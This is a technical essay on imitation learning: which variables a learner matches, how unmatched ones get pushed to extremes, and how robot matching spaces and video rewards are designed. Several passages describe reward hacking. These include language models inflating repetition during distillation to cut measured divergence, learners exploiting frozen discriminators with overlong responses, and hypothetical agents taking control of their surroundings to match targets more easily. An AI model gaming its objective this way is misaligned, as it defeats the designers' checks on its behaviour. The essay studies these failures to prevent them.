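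Adding a task reward can also push unmatched variables to extremes again. Suppose Neth's example had a third feature z, with a minimum of zero, so that the budget became 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 20. A learner that matches x = 3 has 12 units left, which it can divide between y and z in any way. If the designer then adds a reward for y, the learner lowers z to zero so that it can raise y to about 3.46. With x fixed, the earlier argument about omitted attributes applies to y and z.

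Designers sometimes combine a task reward with matching to keep the policy from exploiting the task reward. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) trains a model to produce chords. The model can earn a high task reward through unrealistic shortcuts, so the researchers add a discriminator that rewards chord sequences for resembling real data. This is a sensible use of matching, but the discriminator receives only the chords, so it can't penalise a shortcut that changes something else.

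### Narrow targets and control over disturbances

A very consistent expert can also put pressure on unmatched variables. Suppose a delivery robot matches only whether it arrives on time, and the expert was on time in 99% of runs. In the learner's building, people crossing the corridor hold the robot up, so it is on time in only 90% of runs, which gives a divergence of 0.14 nats. If locking the corridor door brings the robot back to 99%, the divergence falls to zero, so the objective favours locking the door even though the door is an unmatched variable.

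If the expert had been on time in 90% of runs, the learner would already match perfectly, and locking the door would raise the divergence to 0.07. A demonstration that includes ordinary delays therefore discourages the learner from taking too much control. Neth notes that outside events may stop a maximiser from pushing the omitted features to their minimum values, but relying on this would be unwise. The same events can give a learner with a narrow target a reason to take control.

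*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR AI, 2023), however, rates imitation as low-risk in this respect. It argues that a system trained by reinforcement learning on a learned reward has a high incentive to exploit the other models that help train it, while an imitator has a low incentive because it only has to match a set of demonstrations. The nearest thing to reward hacking would then be overfitting, where the imitator copies accidents of the particular recordings, and the article calls this relatively benign.

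Overfitting may resemble other failures of measurement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes it as a special case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Here the measure is the score on a finite sample, and the harm from overfitting depends on what that sample leaves out.

A learner that acts in the world could accept a worse match for a while as it installs surveillance or makes the people around it more predictable, and then imitate them more accurately. Whether the objective rewards this depends on the training method. Behavioural cloning from a fixed dataset doesn't, because the learner can't change the recordings and the people in them didn't install surveillance. But a learner rewarded for choosing what a human would choose in its current situation gains by steering towards situations where the human's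 choice is easy to predict. It would struggle to discover such a plan by trial and error, but might manage it if it understood its own training.

State-distribution matching with recorded demonstrations falls between these two cases. The learner can't change the target, but it can change its surroundings to make the target easier to match, as in the locked-door example. Both that example and the surveillance scenario are thought experiments.

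A much simpler version has appeared in language models. In on-policy distillation, the teacher's probabilities depend on what the learner has already written, so the learner's output affects the target it is trained to match. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) found that the share of repetitive responses rose from 16.8% to 48% during training. In a separate test, the researchers inserted repeated text into the learner's response. With sixteen repetitions, the divergence between learner and teacher was 63 times smaller, and the teacher's predictions became more concentrated on further repetition.

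The test shows that repetition lowers the measured divergence without improving reasoning. The researchers conjecture, plausibly, that this is why repetition spreads during training. Ordinary training can reach this loophole in small steps, without any plan or understanding.

### Discriminators that the learner can exploit

FAR AI rates imitation as low risk, giving behavioural cloning and supervised fine-tuning as examples. Adversarial imitation arguably belongs closer to the high-risk group, where FAR AI puts inverse reinforcement learning, because it trains on a learned reward, the output of the discriminator. In theory this reward is the same everywhere once the match is perfect, but between discriminator updates the learner maximises the current reward. If the updates stop, nothing corrects the learner back towards matching the demonstrations.

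*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) shows what can happen then. The researchers trained language models against discriminators that received only the length of a response and its mix of topics. In one discriminator, fitted to 4,000 demonstrations and then frozen, length contributed

2.57ℓ + 2.75ℓ²

to the score, where ℓ is the number of tokens divided by 2,048. A response of 512 tokens gets about 0.8 from its length, and one of 2,048 tokens gets about 5.3. The demonstrations contained no instruction to write as much as possible, but the score rises with length without any limit. This is the first assumption in the proof about omitted attributes.

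With the discriminator frozen, the learner's responses grew longer and moved away from the expert's in length. The discriminator eventually ranked a learner's response above an expert's more than 90% of the time. The problem subsided when the researchers kept refitting the discriminator to the learner's latest responses, though they don't claim that this would prevent every form of reward hacking. Length was a matched variable here, so including a variable in the matching space doesn't protect it if the discriminator is out of date.

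The reward formula can make this worse. Many adversarial methods use −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate that the data came from the expert. The reward is 0.69 when D is 0.5, 2.3 when D is 0.9 and 6.9 when D is 0.999. A learner can therefore get as much reward from one state where D is wrongly 0.999 as from ten states where D is 0.5. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes the resulting instability and a fix that clips the reward at high values of D. This reward is also never negative, so in tasks without a fixed length, a learner can collect more of it by making each run last longer. Run length is then an unmatched variable that the reward steadily pushes upward.

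In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross and colleagues construct a worst-case proxy for any true value function that varies continuously over a bounded world. The proxy agrees closely with the true function almost everywhere but has a thin spike at the worst state. Tests on sampled states would almost never find the spike, but a strong enough maximiser would end up there. Cross and colleagues admit that the construction isn't very natural, but it explains why high accuracy on ordinary data is weak evidence that a discriminator is safe to maximise.

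Frequent discriminator updates give the learner less time to exploit any one mistake. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that with only one discriminator update per policy update, the discriminator lags behind and the reward becomes noisy and easier to hack. To counter this, the method keeps examples from earlier rounds, updates the discriminator several times before each policy update, and clips each token's reward to a fixed range.

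The standard of comparison can also be at fault when it is up to date. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared two teacher models. One gave higher scores to correct and shorter responses, and the other to overlong and repetitive ones. Each learner picked up its teacher's preferences. The second learner's responses deteriorated as a result, so the cause was again not random drift.

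### What the optimiser does by default

Sometimes nothing in the objective depends on an unmatched variable, even indirectly. The training procedure still has to produce some value for it, and small details can decide which. Take the learner that matches x = 3 exactly and can have any y from 0 to 3.58:

- If nothing favours one y over another, y tends to stay near its starting value, apart from random changes during training.
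- With a bonus for randomness, the learner spreads y evenly over the range, for an average of about 1.8.
- With a penalty for effort, and if more y takes more effort, y goes to zero.

The size of the effort penalty doesn't affect the final result, as long as the match stays exact. No other term opposes the penalty, so a penalty of one millionth leads to the same y as a penalty of one, only more slowly. Designers often add small terms like this to smooth movements, and may not think of them as affecting anything else. Some use the effect deliberately by penalising distance from a base policy they trust.

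These three results follow from the simplified example, but the defaults are harder to determine for large neural networks. Cross and colleagues cite evidence that trained networks tend towards simple functions, but they point out that how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it. This evidence therefore doesn't show whether the simplest way to deliver a cup goes past the vase or through it. Since real training stops before reaching an exact optimum, the starting point may matter more than any bias of the optimiser.

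### When removing the incentive isn't enough

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) examine what a designer achieves by removing all these pressures, so that the learner has no reason to influence an unmatched variable. They first point out that an agent can still have a reason to control a variable left out of the reward if there is a causal path from its actions, through that variable, to the reward. The corridor door is an example, since it affects whether the robot arrives on time.

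To cut such a path, the modified objective evaluates each action as if it had no effect on the protected variable. In one test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route gives a reward of 1. A short route gives 10, but a person is in the way, whom the agent can push into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person, while an agent trained with the modified objective takes the long route because it calculates as if the person will stay in the way whatever it does. If the agent sometimes acts at random, it may still knock the person into the river by accident and then take the short route.

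Farquhar and colleagues call a variable manipulable if deliberate action can easily cause harm through it, and stable if action that isn't aimed at it is unlikely to cause such harm. They compare a variable that is both to a puzzle box that opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. As the accident illustrates, removing the incentive makes a manipulable variable safe only if it is also stable.

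An experiment tested this in a simulated recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users become more interested in whatever the system shows them. An ordinary recommender gradually shifted users towards more predictable tastes. Removing the incentive to change tastes slowed the change but didn't stop it, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed people's tastes somewhat. Accurate recommendations changed them faster, because an accurate system keeps showing people the same topics.

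The same distinction applies to imitation. A learner with no reason to break the vase will probably leave it alone if it stands on a high shelf, but may well knock it over if it's on the edge of the table. Farquhar and colleagues consider stability hard to prove because it is a matter of degree and depends on the circumstances. It is easier to disprove, because if a robot that moves at random often breaks the vase, the designer can't rely on the learner's indifference to protect it.

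## Choosing the physical quantities to match: robot arms and humanoids

The designer has to decide whether to match each variable that the robot can affect, such as the position of a vase on the edge of a table. These variables include the pose of the body (joint angles and speeds), the positions of objects, the forces between the robot and its surroundings, and the robot's actions (motor commands). A simulator can provide all of these for the learner, but demonstrations usually contain only some of them. For example, motion capture records a person's pose by tracking markers on the body, but it doesn't record forces or motor commands, and it often leaves out objects.

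### Matching the movement and rewarding the task

Much of the recent work on humanoids builds on adversarial motion priors, a method from computer animation. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, wanted simulated characters to carry out tasks, such as walking up to a target and punching it, while moving like people. They added two rewards together:

reward = 0.5 × task reward + 0.5 × style reward

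The task reward is a simple handwritten formula, for instance for getting closer to the target. The style reward comes from a discriminator that learns from clips of recorded motion. It receives two successive states at a time, reduced to these features:

- the velocity of the pelvis and how fast it turns
- the rotation and velocity of every joint
- the positions of the hands and feet

All of them are relative to the character's own position and the direction it faces, so the character's place in the room is unmatched, as is everything else in the room. Peng and colleagues deliberately left out task features so that the clips need no labels and can serve many tasks. When a character dribbles a football, for example, the policy receives the ball's position, but the discriminator doesn't.

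Small changes to the feature list can matter. When the researchers removed the velocities, a character that was supposed to roll tended to lie on the ground in a fixed pose instead, even though two successive poses should in principle be enough to work out how fast each joint is moving. Lying still probably matched part of the demonstration well enough, since a roll passes through similar poses.

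Matching a variable can also interfere with the task. In one test, the character had to move at target speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second. With walking, jogging and running clips, it earned 90% of the maximum task reward. With walking clips alone, it earned 46%, because it kept walking even when the target speed was high. The discriminator receives the pelvis velocity, and the walking clips contain no high speeds.

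As with any added task reward, the character may also gain by sacrificing something that neither reward covers.

### An arm that matches eight joint positions

The main experiment in *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) used no task reward, so it is a cleaner test of what happens to an unmatched object. The learner is a 7-billion-parameter policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated arm. It has to pick up an object and put it on a plate, in scenes that vary from run to run. The teacher has the same architecture and had already learned the task through reinforcement learning. Zhu and Wang wanted to know how far a learner can get with only recordings of the teacher, since the owner of a strong robot policy may let others run it without revealing its probabilities.

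The matching space consists of the positions of eight joints at a single moment, six in the arm and two in the gripper's fingers. It excludes the object and the plate. The researchers recorded 1,280 runs of the teacher and took ten samples from each to form a fixed dataset. In each round of training, the learner makes 256 attempts. The discriminator scores ten moments of each attempt, and the total score determines whether the actions in that attempt become more or less likely. Nothing in this procedure depends on whether the object is on the plate, so success is also an unmatched variable.

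The evaluation counted success in two ways, at any point during the run and at the end of it:

| Policy | At any point | At the end | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner before matching | 26.2% | 20.3% | 5.9 |
| After 150 rounds | 68.8% | 46.5% | 22.3 |
| After 300 rounds (best run) | 76.6% | 58.6% | 18.0 |
| Learner trained on the teacher's scores | 81.6% | 59.4% | 22.2 |
| Teacher | 93.8% | 77.3% | 16.5 |

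In most runs, matching the arm's motion therefore made the object's motion match too. Zhu and Wang didn't test why, but their design suggests an explanation. The learner could already do the task about a quarter of the time and could see the object, so its movements were aimed at the object from the start. For such a learner, the easiest way to move like the teacher is probably to do the task better. An object held in the gripper also moves with it. The finger positions give some information about the object too, since fingers stop further apart when they close on something than when they close on air. A learner that started from scratch would have had much less reason to involve the object.

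In one test run, the arm put the object on the plate, then grasped it again and took it away, so the run was a success at some point but not at the end. The discriminator could do little to discourage this, because it scores single moments without their order, and the arm positions in a second grasp resemble those in the first.

Other rows of the table suggest that the missing object position does not explain the whole gap between the two success rates. In the fourth row, the teacher scored every action the learner took. The teacher receives the camera images, so its scores can reflect where the object is, yet the gap was still 22.2 points. The teacher's own success rate drops 16.5 points between the two measures, so the learner may have learned some of the behavior behind the gap from the teacher. The best run also used the same eight features as the run with the 22.3-point gap, but differed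 in making four passes over each batch of attempts instead of one during the second half of training.

The gaps may not differ. Each figure comes from 256 test runs of one trained policy, so each gap after training has a margin of error of about five points. Adding the object's position to the discriminator and training again would show how much leaving it out matters. Zhu and Wang leave richer features to future work, but they did try training the policy from round 150 further with a small added reward for success, weighted at 0.05. After another 150 rounds it scored 69.5% and 46.5%, almost the same as before.

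The best run without the teacher's scores needed five times as many attempts by the learner and 12.5 times as many optimisation passes as the method in the fourth row.

### Adding the robot's actions

An early version of the same system matched actions as well as states, 64 numbers in all. Within a few rounds, its discriminator distinguished the learner from the teacher with nearly 99.8% accuracy, but the learner's success rate stayed at 25.4%. A discriminator can reach that accuracy by relying on a detail of the motor commands unrelated to the task. If it then rates almost everything the learner does as wrong, its scores do little to show which attempts were better.

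Removing the actions didn't solve the problem, however. The version with eight joint positions also stayed at 26.2% until Zhu and Wang raised the policy's learning rate 25-fold. They didn't try actions at the higher rate, so the experiment doesn't show that actions are a bad choice. Ho and Ermon matched actions with good results on simulated robots. The lesson is that the discriminator's accuracy is a very poor measure of how well the learner is doing.

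### Adding the position of the object

A discriminator that receives only the body's pose gives a good sitting motion the same score whether or not there is a chair. *Synthesizing Physical Character-Scene Interactions* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2023) therefore extends adversarial motion priors by also giving the discriminator the object's position and orientation relative to the character. The character learned to carry boxes from about five minutes of recordings of a person carrying one box, together with a task reward and simulated practice on many boxes. It could carry boxes from half to one and a half times the original size, with a success rate of 94.3%.

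Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PhysHSI*, brought this idea to a real humanoid, the Unitree G1, which has 29 joints. The robot learned in simulation to carry a box, sit down, lie down and stand up. At each step the discriminator receives 57 numbers, of which 54 describe the robot's body and three give the position of the object. To measure what the object information contributes, the researchers removed it and trained again:

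| | Carry box: success | Carry box: human-likeness | Sit down: success | Sit down: human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With object | 79.3% | 3.8 | 91.3% | 4.8 |
| Without object | 55.4% | 2.6 | 72.4% | 3.5 |

The human-likeness scores run from 0 to 5 and come from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, that judged clips of the robot.

These drops are large given that the method also has a task reward for getting the box to its destination. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the discriminator uses the object's position to identify the phase of the task. People walk towards the box when it is far away and carry it when it is between their hands. Without those three numbers, a carrying posture with empty hands earns as much style reward as one with a box. The car that drove fast near pedestrians had the same problem. The missing position also explains why human-likeness fell even though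 the matching space still included the robot's body.

Part of the drop may come from how training runs start. Many start in the middle of a recorded motion, with the box placed according to the object annotations. If the researchers also removed the annotations from this step, the comparison mixes two effects. Success at carrying was only 41.2% without these mid-motion starts, so they matter a lot.

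The motion recordings contained no usable record of the box, so the researchers annotated it themselves. They manually marked when it was picked up and put down, and assumed that it was exactly halfway between the hands while being carried. The trained robot therefore keeps the box centred between its hands, and we can't tell from this whether people do the same. Matching another variable requires data for it, and any mistake in that data becomes part of the target.

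The same goes for noise in variables that were already included. When Wang and colleagues skipped smoothing the recorded motion, the human-likeness score for sitting down fell from 4.8 to 1.3, because jittery movements could then pass the discriminator. Success fell only from 91.3% to 87.2%, so the success rate alone would not have revealed most of the damage.

On the real robot, sitting down worked in nine out of ten trials and the full carrying task in six out of ten. The real robot sometimes can't see the box, and the policy then has to act without the box's position. The discriminator always has that position because it is used only during training, in a simulator where the position is always available. A designer can therefore match variables that the finished robot can't measure. Zhu and Wang did this too, since their policy receives images and no joint positions.

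Sometimes the demonstrations don't include the objects involved, and the objects can't be reconstructed. In *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control*, Mo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had only clips of people moving about for tasks such as dodging a ball. They trained an extra model to estimate which clips suit the current situation, based on which of the learner's own movements had earned more reward than expected. They then gave those clips more weight in the style reward, which raised the task reward on all five tasks they tried. However, the learner finds out how to move in response to the ball from the task reward, not from an expert, so the method can't pass on any care that an expert would have taken.

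### Replacing pose with momentum and forces

A humanoid that copies poses well may still fall over when someone pushes it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, argue that recovering from a push depends on momentum and on the forces under the feet, which a pose-based discriminator doesn't receive. They took the pose features out of the matching space and matched these quantities instead, over a short series of steps:

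- the velocity of the centre of mass
- the angular momentum of the whole body, and how fast it changes
- the force under each foot
- whether each foot is on the ground

The discriminator also receives the commanded velocity and the robot's deviation from it, so it can compare a fast walk with fast examples. This avoids the conflict between style and speed in the test with walking clips.

The researchers computed the target behaviour, rather than recording it from a person, using a simplified model that treats the robot as a single rigid block with two feet. For each commanded velocity, they solved for movements that follow the command with little rotation, moderate forces and no foot slipping. They then converted the same movements into joint poses and used these to train a robot with adversarial motion priors. The two methods thus have the same source of demonstrations and differ mainly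 in what they match.

In the main test, a simulated G1 received a sudden push that changed its velocity by 3 metres per second, from the front, the back or either side:

| What the robot was trained on | Stayed upright | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 5.5% | 10.5 s |
| Pose | 73.4% | 4.8 s |
| Momentum, forces and contacts | 91.4% | 2.5 s |
| The same without forces | 82.0% | 3.3 s |
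| The same without angular momentum | 45.3% | 6.7 s |
| The same without contacts | 30.5% | 8.8 s |

Matching momentum, forces and contacts instead of pose shortened recovery time by 47.9%. This figure overstates how much faster the robot recovers when it stays upright, because every fall counts as a fixed, long recovery time. The robot trained with only a task reward nearly always fell, so its recovery time implies that each fall counts as about 11 seconds. On that assumption, robots that stayed upright recovered in roughly 2.6 seconds with pose and 1.7 seconds with the other quantities, a reduction of about a third.

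Lee and colleagues also report that the strongest push at which the robot stays upright more than 80% of the time is 16.7% higher with the new features than with pose (115.5 versus 99 newton-seconds). They tested pushes in steps of 16.5 newton-seconds, so the difference is a single step. The figure for pose also doesn't fit the main test, where the pose-based robot stayed upright only 73.4% of the time under a push of exactly 99 newton-seconds. The advantage is probably real, given the difference in falls, but the 16.7% is rough.

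The last three rows of the table are more useful to a designer. By Newton's laws, the motion of the centre of mass determines the total force under the feet, so the force features mainly add how the two feet share that force. This fits the small loss when the researchers removed them. Removing the contact features did the most damage, even though the forces should make them redundant, since a foot with no force under it isn't on the ground. The joint velocities in adversarial motion priors were another case where information available in principle didn't help the discriminator enough.

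Matching physical quantities isn't always better than matching pose. A robot that matched them without contacts, or without angular momentum, fell more often than one that matched pose. The method of comparison also matters. When Lee and colleagues used the full set of features but replaced the discriminator with a reward for being close to the average of the reference data, only 14.1% of the runs ended without a fall.

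To explain the advantage over pose, the researchers measured how quickly a push shows up in each set of features. The deviation from the reference data reached half its peak after 20 milliseconds in the momentum and force features, compared with 160 milliseconds in the joint features. The gap is partly due to the test, which applies the push as an instant change in velocity, which is one of the features. But a real push also changes the body's momentum before it bends the joints much, so a discriminator that receives momentum can respond sooner.

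### What happens to style when pose is unmatched

If the joint angles are not among the matched variables, the robot can satisfy the discriminator with an unnatural posture. The features of Lee and colleagues include the velocity of the centre of mass but not its height, so a robot that walks in a steady crouch could match them. A robot that holds its arms out stiffly could also match them, provided its momentum matches the demonstrations. Swinging an arm changes the angular momentum, so matching momentum restricts fast arm movements but does not penalize a fixed, unnatural pose.

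*Offline Diversity Maximization Under Imitation Constraints* (Vlastelica, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) compared a four-legged robot with its expert only on the planar and angular velocity of the trunk. It added an objective that rewards the robot for developing several distinct ways of moving, within a limit on how far each may depart from the expert. The robot learned gaits with forward speeds close to the expert's but different trunk heights. The added objective had changed trunk height, which was not one of the matched variables.

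Lee and colleagues had no objective that favours variety, so their robot's posture depends on the task reward, the penalties for undesirable movements and where training started. They acknowledge that their method doesn't enforce natural joint movement, and they report no measure of style, so we don't know how much naturalness the robot lost. The pose-based robot in their comparison also learned from computed movements. A robot that imitates good recordings of people might look better than either, and cope better with pushes than the pose-based one in the table.

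The researchers suggest combining both kinds of feature. An ugly walk may not matter much for a warehouse robot, but it could matter around people, because an unexpected posture makes a robot harder to predict.

### When the expert has a different body

Sometimes the designer can't match the whole pose even in principle, because a person and a robot have different joints and their limbs differ in length and weight. In *Co-Imitation*, Rajani, Arndt and colleagues (2022) use two feature maps, one for each body, to map both into the same space for matching. They placed corresponding markers along the limbs of the person and of a simulated humanoid, and matched the markers' positions and velocities relative to the base of each limb.

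They chose the markers by hand and point out that this choice influences which parts of the behaviour the learner imitates. For instance, relative positions alone can't distinguish running forward from running on the spot, so they added the absolute velocity of the torso for the humanoid.

Their method also changes the learner's body, alternating between training the policy and adjusting the limb lengths to bring the learner's markers as close as possible to the expert's. In one test, the expert was a simulated running animal with two segments in each leg, and the learner had three. The method shrank the extra segment to almost nothing. Matching the marker positions corrected the segment length, even though it was not in the matching space, because the positions depend on it. In the reverse case, where a learner with two segments imitated an expert with three, changing the body did not help.

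The adjusted humanoid came closer than one with a fixed body to recordings of people walking, jogging and kicking a ball. For the kick, it was as close to the recordings as they were to one another, but for walking and jogging a difference remained. These distances were measured between marker positions, which the learner had been trained to match. Rajani and colleagues didn't investigate differences in friction and contact forces, so we can't tell from the results whether the humanoid was as well balanced as the people.

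Even when the robot and the expert share features, the robot may be unable to reproduce the expert's values for them. If the target is out of reach, matching can turn back into maximising. One remedy is to remove the impossible parts of the demonstrations. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) estimates what is possible from the robot's own experience. At first the robot has experienced few movements, so it learns from only some of the demonstrations. As it improves, more of them count as feasible and become part of the target. A filter fixed at the start of training could discard movements that the robot hadn't learned yet.

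For PhysHSI, Wang and colleagues instead converted the human recordings into movements of the robot's own joints before training. This makes every joint comparable, but it can spoil the contacts. Hands that held a box in the recording may end up too far apart to hold it, which is one reason the researchers had to reconstruct the box afterwards.

### Rules for choosing

The evidence behind these rules is mostly from simulation, with a handful of tasks and usually one research group for each method. Applied to the robot that carries a cup past a vase, they would look like this:

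1. Include the objects that the task is about, and those it could damage. The arm of Zhu and Wang managed without, but it started with a policy that already worked fairly often, and success on the plate depended on the arm's own grip. Nothing similar ties the vase to the robot's joints. If the demonstrations contain no vase, the designer has to reconstruct its position or protect it in some other way.

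2. Measure objects relative to the robot, and give them to the same discriminator as the pose. Separate discriminators for the hand and the vase would lose the connection between them.

3. For each failure that would be costly, find the quantity that changes first. A cup spills when it tilts or accelerates sharply, so the cup's tilt and acceleration are better candidates than the angle of the robot's elbow.

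4. Leave out whatever the robot has to do differently from the expert, or tell the discriminator about the difference. If the new kitchen is larger than the one in the recordings, matching the robot's position in the room would keep it away from the far end. If users can ask for different speeds, the discriminator should receive the requested speed, and the demonstrations should cover the whole range.

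5. Don't restrict the matching space to what the robot can sense. If training takes place in a simulator, the discriminator can receive the exact distance to the vase even if the robot's camera often can't see it. The policy still needs some way of knowing that a vase may be there, or it can't act on what it has learned.

6. Check the choice by removing one variable at a time and training again. Physical arguments about which variables are redundant are a good way to draw up a first list, but they were wrong about joint velocities and about foot contacts. The test should count broken vases and spilled cups as well as deliveries, because a change to the matching space can ruin one of these and barely affect the others.

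## Deciding how much of the time order to match

Besides choosing the variables, a designer has to decide whether to compare them moment by moment or over longer stretches of time. In the arm experiment that matched eight joint positions, the discriminator scored single moments, and in one run the arm put the object on the plate and then took it away.

A state distribution records how often each state occurs, but not when. A run that visits A, B and C spends a third of its time in each, and so does a run that visits C, B and A. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "bag of states". A discount factor adds a little information about order, because earlier states count for more. With a discount of 0.99, A gets 33.7% of the weight if it comes first and 33.0% if it comes last. Methods that work from finite recordings often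 drop the discount, which removes this information too.

The starting position and the laws of physics rule out some wrong orders, but not all. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of an expert who moves clockwise around a circle and a learner who moves counterclockwise. The two can start at the same point and visit every position equally often.

### What each kind of comparison leaves undecided

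Matching pairs of successive states solves the problem with the circle, because the expert's pairs and the learner's pairs point in opposite directions. Adding velocity to the matched variables has much the same effect.

Pairs can still lose the order of events if the learner returns to the same matched state in between. Suppose an expert switches off a machine, moves its hand back to a resting position, and then reaches into the machine. If the designer matches only the position of the hand, the expert's sequence is

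rest, switch, rest, inside, rest

A learner that reaches into the running machine first and switches it off afterwards produces

rest, inside, rest, switch, rest

Both sequences contain the same four pairs, once each. Comparing three successive frames would distinguish them, but not if the hand rested for two frames each time.

Matching pairs of consecutive states would be enough if the matched variables made up the complete state and the expert and learner chose their actions from the current state alone. The probability of each next state would then depend only on the current one, so the starting states and the pair frequencies would determine how often every longer sequence occurs. In the example, the complete state includes whether the machine is running. When the matched variables leave out the part of the state that records earlier events, matching pairs may not reproduce the order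 of longer sequences.

| What the designer compares | What remains undecided |
|---|---|
| Single states | The direction of movement and the order of all events |
| Pairs of successive states | The order of events separated by a return to the same matched state |
| Whole sequences, step by step | Nothing about the matched variables, not even pauses |

All three options leave the actions and every other unmatched variable undecided, except where physics ties them to the matched ones.

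The amount of data needed to match sequences grows very quickly with their length. If the designer divides the matching space into ten regions, there are ten frequencies to estimate for single states, 100 for pairs, and 10^20 for sequences of twenty steps. A handful of recordings is far too little data to estimate that many frequencies, so methods that learn from one or two videos instead measure how far a learner's run is from a particular recording.

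### Rewards from one video

A popular way to measure this is optimal transport, which calculates the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, as if they were piles of sand. Applied to video, it works like this:

1. A pretrained image network converts every frame into a list of numbers. The distance d(t, j) measures how different the learner's frame t is from frame j of the demonstration.
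2. Every frame of the learner's run gets the same weight, and so does every frame of the demonstration. Both sets of weights add up to one.
3. An algorithm finds the cheapest way to move the learner's weight onto the demonstration's frames. Call the amount it moves from t to j μ(t, j).
4. The reward for frame t is −Σ_j μ(t, j) d(t, j), so frames that are far from their partners get a lower reward.

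Unlike KL divergence, optimal transport gives a direction to move in even when the learner shares no states with the expert. It therefore also keeps pulling the learner towards a target that the learner can't reach, which puts the unmatched variables at risk.

In *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested such rewards on nine simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-world, with two videos per task. Optimal transport succeeded in 35.5% of test runs on average, compared with 5.2% for a discriminator trained on pairs of successive states. The researchers attributed the discriminator's low success rate to overfitting on so few videos.

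However, the cost of moving weight doesn't depend on the order of the frames. If the demonstration is A, A, B, a learner that visits A, B, A gets a perfect score. Fu and colleagues also note that a frame's reward depends on the rest of the run, so two runs can earn different rewards for identical first steps.

### Three counterexamples

Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, consider tasks where the learner must reach a series of subgoals in order, but not necessarily at the expert's pace. Each frame of the video serves as a subgoal. For each of three existing methods, they construct a small grid world where that method fails.

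The first is optimal transport, which gives a learner the same reward whether it goes round the grid the right way or the wrong way.

Dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition, fixes this by aligning the two sequences so that time never runs backwards. The two first frames must align with each other, and so must the two last frames, but any number of the learner's frames can align with one frame of the demonstration. Stalling is therefore penalized little. For example, a learner might move at most one cell per step along a corridor of numbered cells, with a demonstration that has frames at cells 0, 4 and 8. If the learner walks steadily from 0 to 8, it is usually between two of these cells, and the distances in its best alignment add up to 8. If it stops at cell 4 for good, the distances add up to 4 on the way there, and its last frame adds another 4 because it has to align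 with cell 8. The total is again 8, however long the learner waits. If the demonstration's frames were five cells apart, stalling at the middle one would give a lower total than walking the whole way, 11 instead of 12.

TemporalOT, Fu and colleagues' method, keeps the equal weights of optimal transport but lets a frame correspond only to frames at nearly the same point in the demonstration. It also compares short series of frames instead of single ones. These changes raised average success on the nine tasks from 35.5% to 61.1%. The method assumes that the learner and expert move at similar speeds, and Fu and colleagues tested this assumption by speeding up the expert videos. On a task of putting a basketball through a hoop, success fell from 94.4% to 77.2% with a video three times as fast, and to 43.8% with one four times as fast. They sped up the videos by leaving frames out, and the missing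 frames may account for part of the drop.

A demonstration that changes speed causes a different kind of failure. Suppose its frames are at cells 0, 1, 2, 3 and 8, and the learner has ten steps. Equal weights assign two of the learner's steps to each frame. A learner that walks straight to cell 8 and waits there averages 1.6 cells from its assigned frame, because it is ahead of schedule for most of the run. A learner that spends two steps on each of the first four cells and only gets as far as cell 5 averages 0.7 cells away, so it earns a higher reward even though it never reaches cell 8. Huey and colleagues' third counterexample follows the same pattern.

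### Rewarding ordered coverage

Huey and colleagues' own method, ORCA (short for "ordered coverage alignment"), keeps a running score of how well the learner has covered the demonstration's frames in order. It first turns distances into scores between 0 and 1:

P(t, j) = exp(−λ d(t, j))

The constant λ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The researchers treat P(t, j) as the probability that the learner is at subgoal j at time t. The coverage C(t, j) is then the probability that by time t the learner has covered the first j subgoals in the right order:

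C(t, j) = max{ C(t−1, j), C(t, j−1) · P(t, j) }

The learner either keeps the coverage it already had or improves on it by being at subgoal j now, after covering the earlier ones. For the first subgoal, C(t, 1) is simply the best score so far. If T is the last frame of the demonstration, the reward at time t is

C(t, T−1) · P(t, T)

This reward is high only while the learner is at the final subgoal and has already covered the others. If the reward were C(t, T) instead, the learner could reach the final subgoal once, leave, and still collect the full reward at every later step.

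For a demonstration A, B, C, with P = 1 for a match and 0.01 otherwise, the scores are as follows:

| Learner's position | C(t, 1): A covered | C(t, 2): A, then B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right order: A | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversed order: C | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| A | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The right order ends with a reward of 1 and the reversed order with 0.0001. A learner that goes straight from A to C gets 0.01. In the corridor examples, with λ = 1, a learner stalled at cell 4 gets about 0.02 per step, and the slow learner that stops at cell 5 gets at most 0.05. In both cases, a learner that arrives gets 1.

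The penalty for skipping a subgoal depends on how different its frame looks from the others. If d is 0.1, skipping the frame reduces the reward by only a tenth, to 0.90. Because the scores are also multiplied together, a learner that scores 0.99 on every frame of a 100-frame demonstration gets a final reward of 0.37, and one that scores 0.95 gets 0.006. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) criticises ORCA for both problems. It overstates the first by saying that ORCA allows skipping without any penalty, but a small penalty may not stop a learner from skipping an important step.

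### How much the order was worth

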